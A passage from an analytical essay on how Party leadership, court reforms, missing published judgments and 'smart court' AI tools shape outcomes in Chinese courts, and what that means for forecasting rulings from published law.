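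On its face, the 2014 decision tells courts to refuse unlawful demands from Party or government bodies. Ling Li argues, however, that the rules limiting political-legal committees never authorised a court to refuse an unwarranted instruction from a superior Party leader. Her point is stronger where the law allows two outcomes and the leader tells the court which to choose, because the court cannot then refuse on the ground that the instruction is illegal. Article 30 of the 2019 regulation also requires the court's Party group to carry out the decisions of higher Party organisations.

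Before the reforms that began in 2014, county and city governments paid for their local courts and local politicians controlled senior appointments, which gave judges reason to protect local companies. The central leadership started to move both powers to the province, first in six pilot provinces and cities. Provincial selection committees now assess the professional ability of new judges. Provinces have carried out the funding change unevenly, and some cities and counties still pay for their courts.

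When the province controls a court's budget, a county Party secretary loses leverage over the court, but the provincial Party committee does not. The reform therefore protects judges from local officials while leaving them under Party leadership. Xin He said in the 2025 discussion that local courts, once often agents of local government, now follow central policy more closely. Dai, in the same discussion, called the reforms largely superficial. Both can be right if courts now answer to a different level of the Party.

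### A disputed flat in Shaanxi

Xin He could follow one property dispute closely because he had both the committee's minutes and an interview with the responsible judge. In 2000 a woman sold a colleague her right to buy a flat sponsored by their employer. The colleague paid 10,000 yuan for the right, about the market rate. House prices then tripled over a decade, and the woman sued to cancel the sale, citing a law that forbade such transactions. Both sides agreed that the sale was voluntary, and courts had no clear rule for deciding the case.

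The responsible judge supported the seller, who worked part-time at the court as a lay assessor, a citizen who sits alongside judges. When the case reached the adjudication committee, every member except the president spoke in her favour before he had said anything. A majority vote would have decided the case for her. The president, who had a connection to the buyer, argued that cancelling a harmless sale ten years later would have bad social consequences, and suggested consulting the intermediate court.

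He had led that court's criminal division before taking his post, and he had considerable influence over its replies. The court considered the sale valid. The committee then discussed the case again, and all the other members changed their minds and supported him.

The president's rank let him use both formal channels, the adjudication committee and the request to the higher court, to his advantage. Xin He's account mentions no instruction from a political-legal committee or any other Party body. A filtered forecast should leave out the president's private motive. But Xin He found the president's argument sensible and thought that a judgment for either side would have passed as correct under the law of the time, so even a perfect filter might not have changed the forecast.

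The parties could see almost none of this. When the committee had decided a case in that court, the judgment noted this in a standard phrase but left out the committee's reasons and its members' names. The minutes went into a part of the file closed to the parties. In two decades nobody had asked a committee member to step aside for a conflict of interest, because the parties didn't know who was deciding.

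Since 2019 the revised Organic Law of the People's Courts has required judgments to disclose the committee's decision and its reasons, unless the law provides otherwise. In this case the published reason would presumably have been that the sale was valid, which was also the intermediate court's view. It would not have mentioned the president's connection to the buyer or his influence at the court above. An AI system trained on published judgments would learn that the court upheld the sale but could not learn how the president had brought that about.

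## How often does party leadership change the outcome of a case?

Nobody has measured how often Party leadership changes a judgment. That would require comparing a court's decision with the one it would have reached without the Party, and China has no courts outside the Party's leadership. Researchers can make narrower comparisons, such as rulings before and after a reform, or court outcomes for firms with and without political connections. Their findings vary greatly with the type of case.

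Political trials are a tiny share of Chinese court cases, so even if the Party dictated the verdict in every one, well over 99 per cent of judgments would be unaffected. The courts concluded 36.2 million cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report. About 62 per cent were civil or commercial, 29 per cent concerned the enforcement of earlier judgments, 4 per cent were criminal and 2 per cent were suits against the government.

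### Commercial disputes

The strongest evidence concerns suits between companies from different places. A company normally has to sue another in the defendant's home court. The Supreme People's Court surveyed local judges just before the 2014 reform began moving control of court budgets and appointments to the provinces, and 68 per cent named local protectionism as the major reason for biased rulings.

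Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, used the reform to measure the bias. They collected 133 million judgments from 2014 to 2021 from China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public database, and selected more than six million suits between firms. The losing side is supposed to pay the court fees, so they defined each side's win rate as the share of the fees its opponent had to pay. A defendant that paid 30 per cent of the fees had a win rate of 70 per cent.

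The reform started with 152 courts in 2014 and had reached more than 70 per cent of China's roughly 3,500 courts by the end of 2021. Liu and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each reformed court with the change over the same period in courts still waiting for the reform, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all courts equally. The comparison would be misleading if win rates in the two groups had already been diverging, but they moved in parallel before the reform. Local economic conditions, past win rates and local leaders' political ties did not predict which places reformed first.

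After the reform, local defendants' average win rate against outside plaintiffs fell by 3.3 percentage points from 45 per cent. About three-quarters of these suits end in complete victory for one side, so the change is roughly equivalent to a different winner in one case in thirty. In suits between two local firms, the win rate didn't change.

Part of the change could have come from different cases reaching court. Outside companies filed 6.3 per cent more suits after the reform, and smaller companies began to sue larger local ones. To separate this from a change in the judges, Liu and colleagues looked only at cases filed in the six months before a court's reform, and compared those decided just before it with those decided just after. The same judges ruled less often for the local side after the reform, and the effect was larger than the average of 3.3 points. The new suits came from weaker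 plaintiffs, which had made the effect on judges look smaller than it was.

The reform mainly turned large wins for the local defendant into large losses, with little change in between, so local protection had probably reversed the outcome of a minority of cases rather than slightly tilting all of them. The judges' work also improved by several measures. They approved outside plaintiffs' requests to examine evidence or call experts 24.7 per cent more often, they wrote longer legal reasons, and outside plaintiffs appealed less. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that judges hadn't simply started selling their decisions to both sides.

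Political connections mattered at every level, but the reform weakened only the local ones. The win rate of firms with procurement contracts from county or city governments fell by 15.8 per cent, while that of firms with provincial or central government contracts showed no detectable change. Local defendants' win rate fell by 5.3 percentage points against plaintiffs from another county in the same province, compared with 1.8 points against plaintiffs from another province. The reform was also less effective where the local leader had once worked in the provincial government.

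Most of what the reform removed counts as court capture, because local officials who protect a company in this way break the Party's own rules. An earlier version of the economists' paper was titled *Judicial Independence, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, while the 2024 version describes a move towards "rule by law", in which the top leadership uses law as a tool of government. In these cases central Party leadership brought outcomes closer to what the statutes require. The nearest evidence on how often provincial or central leaders push outcomes away from the statutes is that well-connected firms kept their advantage.

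The study also shows why raw win rates are a poor measure of bias. Outsiders who expect a biased court sue only with a very strong case, or settle, so a win rate that looks fair can hide bias. Even before the reform, local defendants won slightly less than half the time. Win rates in every other type of case have the same problem.

### Suits against the government

A person or company can sue a government body over an official act such as a fine, a demolition or a refused licence. More than 330,000 such suits reached courts of first instance in 2025, 13.9 per cent more than the year before, according to GMT8 Press' *Administrative case appeal rate and application for retrial rate decrease year-on-year* (2026), a brief account of a court press conference. These figures suggest that people still think suing is worthwhile.

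The most useful figure would be the share of plaintiffs who win each year. The Supreme People's Court reported only that the rate at which agencies lose fell by 0.7 percentage points in 2025, and only for cases that had already gone through administrative reconsideration, a review within the government. Because the court did not report the rate itself, the fall could have been from 10 per cent or from 40 per cent, which would mean very different chances for a plaintiff.

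Even the fall in the rate at which agencies lose cases is hard to interpret. The court presents it as a sign that agencies are following the law more closely, but judges might also have become more willing to accept what agencies do. In 2025 the courts ran joint training for judges and the officials whose decisions they review, to unify standards. This could teach officials to follow the law or teach judges to see cases as officials do, and the loss rate would fall either way.

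A count of judgments also misses plaintiffs who get something without winning. In a case from Henan province, a company challenged a fine for air pollution. The court found that the company had spent heavily on cleaner materials. The court then mediated a settlement, after which the agency reduced the fine. The company would not appear in the statistics as a successful plaintiff.

Courts sometimes rule against local governments. In one case from the same report, a local government had given one company the exclusive right to run shared electric bikes, and the court annulled the decision as an abuse of administrative power. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu, 2026) presents judicial control of administrative power as serving the Party's policy of a unified national market. A plaintiff's chances are therefore probably better when the local government has violated central policy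 as well as the law. An agent that treated all Party influence as hostile to plaintiffs would misjudge such cases.

### Criminal trials

Chinese courts acquitted 294 people in 2025. Prosecutors charged 1.404 million people that year, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's 2026 work report, or about 4,800 for every acquittal. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people because some trials run into the next year, but acquittals would still be rare after any reasonable adjustment.

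Chinese courts acquitted 3,221 defendants from 2021 to 2025, 41.2 per cent fewer than in the previous five years. The Supreme People's Court attributes the fall to reforms that made the trial the centre of criminal procedure and made police, prosecutors and courts check one another more effectively. On this account, fewer innocent people reach trial. Zhu reports that the low number of acquittals has prompted debate among Chinese academics and defence lawyers. Caixin's *Why China's Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026) covered entrepreneurs' concern about the decline.

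The official explanation is partly right, because prosecutors do filter cases. In 2025 investigators sent them 1.75 million people for possible prosecution, as Shan (2026) reported in the prosecutors' newspaper, and they charged about 350,000 fewer, though some of the difference is cases still under review. Courts also let prosecutors withdraw charges against 1,235 people, four times the number acquitted, and a withdrawal isn't recorded as a loss for the prosecutor. Most crimes were minor. The most common charge was dangerous driving, with about 232,000 cases, which are usually decided by a blood test.

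Other figures in the same report fit the official account less well. Petitions to reopen criminal cases fell only from 30,000 in 2021 to 26,000 in 2025, a smaller drop than one would expect if wrongful convictions had become much rarer. Acquittals on retrial fell from 116 to 39 over the same period, so a petitioner's chance of acquittal fell from about one in 260 to one in 670. Guilty people file petitions too, so these figures don't prove that courts are leaving more mistakes uncorrected, but they weaken the claim that acquittals fell only because policing and prosecution improved.

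None of these numbers isolates the Party's influence. A judge may convict because the evidence is strong, because an acquittal would embarrass the police, or because a political-legal committee has already decided the case, and the total counts all of these convictions alike.

General policy has a more visible effect than instructions in individual cases, because it changes thousands of outcomes at once. In late 2023 the Supreme People's Court, the prosecutors and the police issued new guidelines on drunk driving. Courts sentenced 320,000 people for the offence in 2023 and 231,000 in 2025, though the legislature had not changed its wording. Accidents caused by drink also fell, so part of the drop may be due to more careful driving. But the guidelines probably changed far more criminal outcomes than secret instructions in individual cases could, and a lawyer could have read them in advance.

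### Prosecutions of speech and of lawyers

Political prosecutions usually end in conviction under an ordinary statute. In December 2015 a Beijing court convicted Pu Zhiqiang, a lawyer known for free-speech cases, of inciting ethnic hatred and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", based on a handful of his microblog posts. It gave him a suspended sentence of three years. Wang Quanzhang, a rights lawyer detained in a nationwide crackdown in 2015, had a closed trial, and in January 2019 the court sentenced him to four and a half years for subversion. In April 2023 a court in Shandong province sentenced the legal scholar Xu Zhiyong to 14 years and the lawyer Ding Jiaxi to 12, also for subversion. The Supreme People's Court listed among its achievements for 2025 the punishment of Li Yanhe, a publisher based in Taiwan, for inciting separatism.

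These cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because people remember them for their severity. Official totals don't help much either. In the court's breakdown of first-instance criminal cases, a residual category that includes crimes against national security makes up 0.02 per cent, or around 200 cases in a year with about a million. But "picking quarrels" falls under disturbing social order, a category that makes up 26 per cent of cases and is mostly non-political. The statistics don't show how many of those cases are prosecutions for speech.

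The Party probably exerts its influence on these cases before trial. Courts convict nearly every defendant, so leaders who want a critic in prison may need only to have him charged. Article 35 of the constitution promises freedom of speech, but the criminal law punishes inciting separatism or subversion without saying precisely where lawful criticism ends. Officials draw that line when they choose whom to prosecute. Once Pu and Wang were charged, an observer could correctly predict their convictions without assuming political interference, but predicting that a particular post would lead to a prosecution was much harder.

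### Fraenkel's dual state

Ernst Fraenkel, a German lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, described a similar mixture in *The Dual State* (1941). He argued that in Nazi Germany a "normative state" of statutes and courts continued to handle contracts, property and ordinary crime, while a "prerogative state" acted against the regime's enemies without legal limits. The political authorities decided which of the two handled each matter, so ordinary law protected a person only as long as the authorities took no interest in him. Fraenkel thought the regime tolerated the normative state because a capitalist economy needs predictable rules.

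Much of this fits China. As Ling Li argues, the Party decides which disputes count as routine, much as Fraenkel's political authorities did. The economic argument also fits. Liu and colleagues found that outside investment in a county rose by 11.2 per cent after its courts came under provincial control, as one would expect if investors value impartial courts. A leadership that wants this investment has reason to let courts apply ordinary law.

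But the two halves are less separate in China than in Fraenkel's Germany, where the secret police could seize a man after a court had acquitted him. Chinese authorities try political defendants in the ordinary courts and convict them there. Politics also affects ordinary cases, since a company's chances in a contract dispute depend partly on which level of government buys from it. That advantage varies by degree, with no clear boundary between law and power. The central leadership also influences ordinary cases through general policy, as with drunk driving, without overriding anyone's judgment. Fraenkel's theory is good at predicting where the Party will leave courts alone, but less good at explaining how it influences the cases it cares about.

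### Toward law or away from it

Scholars disagree about whether law has gained or lost influence in China. In *China's Turn Against Law* (2011), Carl Minzner, an American specialist in Chinese law, argued that leaders alarmed by protests and petitions were retreating from the court-centred reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, reviving mediation and tightening political control over judges. In *China's Turn Toward Law* (2019), Taisu Zhang and Tom Ginsburg argued that courts had gained power over the following decade because the central leadership wanted them to have it. They see "a straightforward connection with the Party leadership's interest in sociopolitical control and economic development" (quoted in Liebman, Stern and colleagues, *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, 2023).

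Officials had recognised local protectionism as a problem since the 1990s, but the court reform came only in 2014. Liu and colleagues draw on Zhang and Ginsburg to explain the timing. For three decades China had relied on local governments to drive growth, and those governments would have fought a reform that took away their control of the courts. On this account, the courts became stronger because Xi Jinping had concentrated power in Beijing, which weakened local opposition and gave the centre more reason to curb local abuses.

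Neither side expects Chinese courts to restrain the top leadership, so the advantage that well-connected firms kept after the reform doesn't show which side is right. How courts treat everyone else is a better test. In suits against locally connected firms, judges began to follow the law more closely, which a general turn away from law can't easily explain. Other evidence favours Minzner. The courts are again promoting mediation, and in 2025 outside organisations settled 654,000 disputes through the courts' mediation platform, a rise of 430 per cent. Acquittals also fell, though better screening by prosecutors could explain some of the drop.

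Law may well have come to constrain county officials more while protecting defendants and critics less. Liu and colleagues' evidence that it constrains county officials more ends in 2021. Outsiders can now read far fewer judgments, so what they know about later years depends more on the totals that the Supreme People's Court chooses to announce.

### The missing judgments

Since 2014 Chinese courts have had to post most of their decisions on China Judgments Online. They never posted all of them, and the share they posted is hard to calculate because China doesn't systematically publish how many cases each court hears. Wu and Yang's *Missing Cases in China's Courts* describes a way to estimate it from the case numbers on published judgments, since each division of a court numbers its cases in order through the year.

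Statisticians in the Second World War used the same idea to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If *k* is the number of published judgments and *m* is the highest case number among them, the estimated total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For example, if a division has published four judgments and the highest number is 60, the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1, or 74 cases, which means the division has published about 5 per cent of its cases. Wu and Yang compared estimates with 110 figures from courts' own records and report a median error of 4.1 per cent for criminal cases and 9.5 per cent for civil and administrative ones.

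By this method, from 2013 to 2018 courts published about 68 per cent of criminal cases, 57 per cent of suits against the government and 40 per cent of civil cases. Coastal provinces tended to publish more than western ones, and courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published much less. Publication then fell sharply. The South China Morning Post reported that the database held 75.87 per cent of criminal judgments from 2018 but only 8.32 per cent of those from 2022. Courts posted 19.2 million documents of all kinds in 2020 and about 5.1 million in 2023, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). The number rose to 10.98 million in 2025.

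Officials have also taken down judgments that were already public. ChinaFile noted that they removed at least 11 million cases over three months in early 2021 in what they called a "migration", though some may have returned later. Wu and Yang estimate that more than 600,000 criminal cases alone disappeared in 2020 and 2021. Liebman and colleagues compared the site with their own copy of 42 million cases and concluded that the deletions were often improvised. Officials worried about the courts' image, about exposing social problems or other state bodies, and about copycat crimes. A few sensitive cases could lead them to remove every case involving the same type of crime, including routine ones, an effect Liebman and colleagues call "sensitivity contagion". Dui Hua found that judgments on state security and cult offences had disappeared, along with all the Supreme People's Court's reviews of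 death sentences.

These losses affected Liu and colleagues less than most researchers, because they had copied the site daily since 2018 and kept what officials later deleted. They estimate that they lack 21 per cent of first-instance civil suits, compared with the 60 per cent implied by Wu and Yang's figure. Part of the difference is probably because courts later posted a backlog of old cases, and Liu and colleagues kept collecting until August 2022. They also checked that courts did not publish more or less after the reform. Their estimate of the reform's effect is therefore fairly reliable, but the missing cases could still distort a simple average of who wins.

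The study would be harder to repeat today. Courts had begun to replace judges' names with "XXX" in published judgments, and without names a researcher can't compare the same judge before and after a reform. In January 2026 the Supreme People's Court ordered courts to stop removing the names. There is now an internal database of judgments that only court staff can use. Liu and colleagues write that it replaced the public site in 2024, but Wu and Yang report that the public site is still running, and the Supreme People's Court's count for 2025 confirms this.

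### Forecasting from published law

Published law is the best guide in commercial suits between companies without political connections. The reform changed the winner in about one such case in thirty, so local politics was never the main source of uncertainty. Ordinary legal doubt probably causes more errors, as in the Shaanxi flat sale, which judges could defensibly have decided either way. Where one side has connections, a forecaster can often find them in public procurement records and adjust the odds. But that adjustment would be based on politics, so an agent that made it would be predicting the court without learning more about the law.

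In suits against the government, a forecaster can learn from the statutes which arguments are available but not how often they succeed. It would help more to know which level of government is the defendant and whether central policy favours the plaintiff. Even in the better years for publication, about four in ten judgments were missing, and courts may well have withheld the more embarrassing ones.

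Criminal verdicts are the easiest to predict and the least informative. A program that always answered "guilty" would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time because of how prosecutors choose whom to charge. An AI agent needs to know whether an act is legal before anyone has been charged, and it can't learn that from the conviction rate among people already on trial.

In political cases, conviction is close to certain once the authorities charge someone, but nobody publishes the decisions that determine what they will charge. Records of these cases have also been lost, so a system trained on the surviving judgments would find few examples of speech that led to prison, and might wrongly conclude that such speech was safe.

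## What do China's smart courts automate?

Chinese courts use software to find similar past cases, check evidence, flag unusual judgments and draft the reasons for decisions. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, a judge must still decide every case. The rules leave open how much the software influences her and who finds out when she ignores it.

Zhou Qiang first used the term "smart court" in the Supreme People's Court's 2016 work report, where he asked courts to leave digital trails at every stage of a case. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, call "smart court" an umbrella term because local courts have built many different systems. According to the Supreme People's Court's development plan for 2019 to 2023, more than 90 per cent of courts had automated the assignment of cases and the oversight of trials.

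### Similar cases and deviation warnings

The Supreme People's Court began work on a national legal database called Faxin in 2012 and launched it in 2016. Judges, lawyers and the public can search it for laws, judicial interpretations and past cases. A newer system, Faxin 2.0 Smart Push, runs inside the platforms judges use for their work. It uses the details of a pending case to give the judge similar cases, the relevant laws and a recommended sentence. It also warns her if her judgment departs too far from the average in similar cases.

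A warning shows only that a judgment is unusual. Suppose courts have usually given 10 to 14 months in prison for a certain kind of assault, and a judge drafts a sentence of 20 months. The software would give the same warning whether she had been careless, taken money from the victim's family, or noticed a cruelty that the software didn't record. The software also needs a settled practice for comparison, so it would have been little help in the Shaanxi flat sale, where courts had no clear rule.

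The judge receives the matches and warnings, but Papagianneas and Junius argue that the system also lets the central court leadership monitor judges. They add that departing from the consensus might seriously affect a judge's career. If so, a judge has reason to stay near the average even when she thinks it is wrong.

*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) uses the similar-case and sentencing tools to explain what Chinese courts mean by reliable AI. Courts in the United States, Britain and Australia mostly test an AI system's output case by case, when the opposing lawyers challenge it. Chinese courts aim for "aggregate reliability", the paper's term for uniform results across the whole system, and pursue it by controlling the data in advance. A criminal sentence can therefore meet the software's standard and still be unsuitable for the particular defendant. The paper describes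 these tools as in current use, but its sources for them date from 2021 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of how judges use the tools in 2026.

Some courts also have machines that estimate people's chances of success before they sue, according to HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice* (2021). These machines are a simple working version of the prediction rule, run by the courts themselves. A person who learns that she has a one-in-ten chance may well settle, and she can't tell from the number whether the law is against her or local judges favour her opponent.

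### Checking evidence in Shanghai

On 6 February 2017, Shanghai's High Court began developing an AI system for criminal cases, usually called Project 206 after that date. Its official name, "Trial-centred Litigation Reform Software", refers to the reforms that the Supreme People's Court credits for the fall in acquittals.

Investigators, prosecutors and judges all use the system. It takes in the evidence in a criminal file and transcribes any audio and video. It then extracts facts, shows how the items of evidence relate to one another and checks each item against the standards for its type. It can also estimate the "social harm" of an offence, recommend similar cases and suggest a sentencing range. Cui Yadong, the court's president when the project began, wrote a book about the system and claims, among other things, that it turns the administration of justice into a real science.

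The system could protect defendants if it revealed gaps in the evidence early enough for prosecutors to drop weak cases. That would fit the official explanation for the low acquittal rate. But a file can meet every formal standard and still contain a false confession, and a judge may examine evidence less carefully if the software has already approved it.

Liu Zifan, a legal scholar in Guilin, raised a related objection in *司法人工智能* (2022), an article on the risks of Project 206. A criminal trial should have three sides, with a neutral judge between the prosecution and the defence. Liu argued that AI which makes state agencies better at handling cases could unbalance this structure, and proposed using AI to help the parties conduct their own cases as well. He also argued that the technology threatens the courts' independent exercise of their powers, a principle in Article 131 of the constitution.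 But Article 131 bars interference by administrative organs, social organisations and individuals, and software that a court has built for itself is none of these.

Lim and Akdemir list Project 206 among the courts' AI systems in 2026, relying on the same older sources.

### Drafting judgments in Shenzhen

In June 2024, the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, introduced a system based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the system draws on the Supreme People's Court's legal database, analyses the facts and the main issues, retrieves precedents and drafts the reasoning of a judgment. It can also analyse the parties' statements during a hearing as they make them.

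*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) is a case study of the court, which Liu and Li believe may be the first in the world to use a language model systematically to write its opinions. They found that judges regularly make an initial decision, have the model generate reasoning to support it, and then revise the text into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last.

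In this sequence, the model writes reasons for an outcome it did not choose, and it could presumably write equally fluent reasons for the opposite outcome. Judges everywhere sometimes decide first and find the reasons afterwards, but a judge who has to write them herself may discover that they don't work and change her mind. A model that always produces a passable argument makes that less likely.

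The model may also influence the judge's first decision, because the tools that the Academy describes pick out the main issues and analyse testimony while the case is still going on. Liu and Li's sequence covers the drafting stage and would not capture that earlier influence.

By the court's figures, it resolved 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases in the three months after the launch than before, and each judge in those fields resolved 49 a month instead of 33, a rise of 48.5 per cent. Both increases can be right only if the number of judges counted fell by about an eighth, so part of the gain per judge came from fewer judges sharing the work. In 2025, each Shenzhen judge handled an average of 744 cases, roughly three per working day and 249 more than in 2024, according to court figures reported in Zheng (2026), *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*.

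Some of this growth would have happened without AI, since courts across China concluded 8.9 per cent more cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report. The starting point is also uncertain, because the Academy put the usual load at nearly 600 cases per judge a year, while the court's later figures imply 495 for 2024. All these numbers come from officials with a reason to promote the system. They measure speed and do not cover appeals and retrials, where an increase in mistakes would show up.

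By 2026 Shenzhen's system covered 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing to the preparation of documents, and Zheng reported that the courts of dozens more cities would adopt it. The Supreme People's Court launched its own model, the Faxin legal language model, in late 2024 (Caixin, 2025). The model shares a name with the older database but belongs to the same generation of technology as Shenzhen's system. Its launch does not show how many judges use it now, and there is much less evidence about its effects than about those of Shenzhen's system.

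### Who decides, and who is responsible

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets the main rules for these tools. Under Article 5, AI may never replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Its results can serve only as a reference, the person who decides the case is responsible for the decision, and users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The court wanted a working national system by 2025 and a mature one, with widely accepted rules, by 2030.

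Article 5 protects judges less than it appears to. It lets AI results serve as a reference both for deciding cases and for supervising the people who decide them. In the Chinese text, the second purpose is *shenpan jiandu guanli*, the usual term for court leaders' oversight of trials. The opinion lists similar-case search and drafting in Article 8, on help with cases, but deviation warnings in Article 10, on court management, alongside checks for corruption and irregular conduct. A judge can refuse help with her drafting, but if court leaders count as the users of the deviation warnings, the right to stop using them may belong to the leaders.

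The opinion also requires developers to build "Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of public virtues, into the whole process of making and running court AI. Developers must make the tools' workings explainable and open to review by the responsible authorities, but the opinion doesn't give the parties in a case the same right of inspection. Lim and Akdemir see this as part of a general difference in what "transparency" means. In common-law courts it mainly lets the parties challenge a result, while in China it mainly lets supervisors see what judges and machines have done.

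Senior judges have repeated the rule that people decide cases. Liu Guixiang, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, warned of bias, opacity and leaks of private information, and said humans must make final decisions, as Yoo (2025) reported in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*. Zhang Jun, the court's president, told the national legislature in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

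In May 2026 the Shenzhen court and three research institutions issued a guide to AI agents in court work, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026). Liu Zhuang, who co-wrote the study of Shenzhen's judges, was one of its two drafters. The guide recommends agents for repetitive work such as serving documents and entering data. The first risk it lists is that agents could hollow out the core powers of judges. Liu and Li observed that the judge decided first, an order that would be harder to maintain if agents prepared the whole case, because an agent plans its own steps.

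The Supreme People's Court issued another opinion on AI, with 24 articles, on 7 September 2026. It mainly covers how judges should decide disputes about AI, such as those over deepfakes, training data and self-driving cars (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*, 2026). The news agency Qazinform lists the use of AI in court proceedings among the opinion's subjects in *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*. The 2022 opinion is still the general statement of what court AI may do.

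Some press accounts describe more automation than these rules allow. The Nation (2026) wrote that China employs AI judges and that its government claims they adjudicate millions of cases a year. Article 5 would forbid AI from deciding those cases. The figure more likely counts cases in which software did some of the work, though when a hurried judge handles a simple dispute, there may be little difference between software assisting and software deciding.

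The public may not notice such a difference. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who consulted an algorithm but kept the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than a person. Human involvement removed that gap overall, even if the human barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The experiments did not involve Chinese courts, but they suggest that public confidence would be poor evidence that Article 5 is working.

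### Tests of language models as judges

A court that wants uniform results might reasonably prefer a language model to a judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, while sympathy did not.

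Both experiments used invented cases and did not test the tools that Chinese courts run. They suggest why such tools would suit a programme of uniform judging, since a model that follows precedent closely will tend to reproduce existing practice. But when the model is wrong, every copy may make the same mistake, whereas human judges will make different mistakes and some will get the case right.

Models can also be consistently unfair. *JustEva* (2025) presents a toolkit for measuring how fairly language models apply the law, and gives their use in helping judges draft documents as one reason for building it. The paper says a model can fail by not grasping legal knowledge well enough, or by learning too much from past judgments and repeating their unfairness. Better training reduces the first problem and can make the second worse, so a model's accuracy in predicting past Chinese judgments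 is no evidence that it is fair.

A model could learn things from Chinese accident judgments that it would not learn from statutes. Stern, Liebman and colleagues studied 9,485 tort cases and found courts imposing liability on people who had an ethical duty to the victim but no legal one, such as those who had taken part in an activity with the victim or controlled the place where the harm occurred. The courts stretched the law to share losses across a community. A model trained on these cases would probably treat such liability as law, and so give a defendant a more accurate idea of whether she will have to pay than she would get from the statute.

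### Less favouritism or more supervision

In the official account, court AI makes judging fairer. Papagianneas and Junius analysed policy documents, development plans, court rules and case studies in which local courts described their own systems. These texts present corruption, human error and inconsistent judgments as problems that technology can reduce. On this reading, software reduces the kind of influence that the Shaanxi court president had over his colleagues. If a computer assigns cases, he can't choose a friendly judge, and if everyone can see judgments in similar cases, he has to explain why a case should be decided differently.

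China began moving case assignment away from court leaders in 2014. Zuo, who studies the rollout of algorithmic assignment, points out a trade-off. Random assignment limits discretion but can send a case to a judge without the right experience. A machine-learning system can match cases to judges but may inherit biases from its training data.

The evidence that software has reduced favouritism is thin. Papagianneas and Junius report no empirical proof that Faxin's recommendations make outcomes more consistent. The best evidence of fairer judging is the fall in local defendants' win rates after provinces took over court budgets and appointments. Faxin is an unlikely cause, because courts not yet reformed had access to it too. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* reports that Li and Chen surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people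 seeking legal aid. They found that technology was helping courts with their backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle. Such gains in speed and cost are easier to observe than impartiality.

The other reading is that the tools mainly let senior leaders supervise judges more closely. The evidence on the tools' design is strong. In Jiangxi province, the courts' case-management platform records each judge's actions under a personal account, and this record can affect the judge's performance assessment. A platform in Hebei flags "troublesome cases" for supervisors and tracks key steps daily. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan, software screens new cases for certain keywords and sends the cases it flags to senior court leaders, who must review them. The software can also alert a higher court to a sensitive case.

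The Yibin platform turns an informal practice into a procedure. Under the older methods, a court president might telephone a judge or call her into his office without leaving a record in the file. The platform records the leader's actions as well as the judge's, which can deter a president from helping a friend because the risk is greater. But it also makes political supervision more reliable, because it guarantees that he looks at every case the authorities consider sensitive.

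Papagianneas and Junius conclude that, in the official view, the tools make justice fairer partly because they improve the party-state's ability to intervene. They criticise other scholars for treating tighter control as an unfortunate side effect when it may be a goal. Chinese scholars openly discuss it as a goal. In *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, a review of their work, Papagianneas found that four ideas guide the debate, one of which links transparency to supervision. This evidence comes mostly from documents that explain what the tools are for, and the local courts that wrote the case studies had a strong incentive to describe their software as effective.

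Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, are more doubtful that the tools give leaders as much control as promised. They trace how Chinese courts came to use automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise decisions, and point out that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. The technology could even create new blind spots in the state's monitoring of its officials. For instance, if judges learn to keep their decisions near the average, supervisors will see fewer unusual judgments even if judging has not improved. Stern and colleagues also expect the tools to weaken judges' authority.

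The two readings lead to the same predictions in most cases, because a bribed judgment and a politically awkward one can both be unusual. Their predictions would differ where central policy favours one side. If the software flagged judgments that depart from the law in the government's favour as readily as judgments against the government, this would support the official account. Court leaders hold the warning records that could show which reading is right.

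### From court AI to outside AI

Judgments are also training data for other AI systems, including those that people might use as law-following agents. Court AI is trained on past judgments and helps produce new ones, so an outside system trained on the new ones learns partly from the court's software. There is good evidence for some of these steps, but others are inferences.

Lim and Akdemir describe court AI systems trained on selected material, mainly statutes, regulations and judgments from the public database. Officials have kept many judgments out of that database, so the judgments these systems learn from are a screened sample. Lim and Akdemir add that neither judges nor litigants have a recognised role in challenging the selection.

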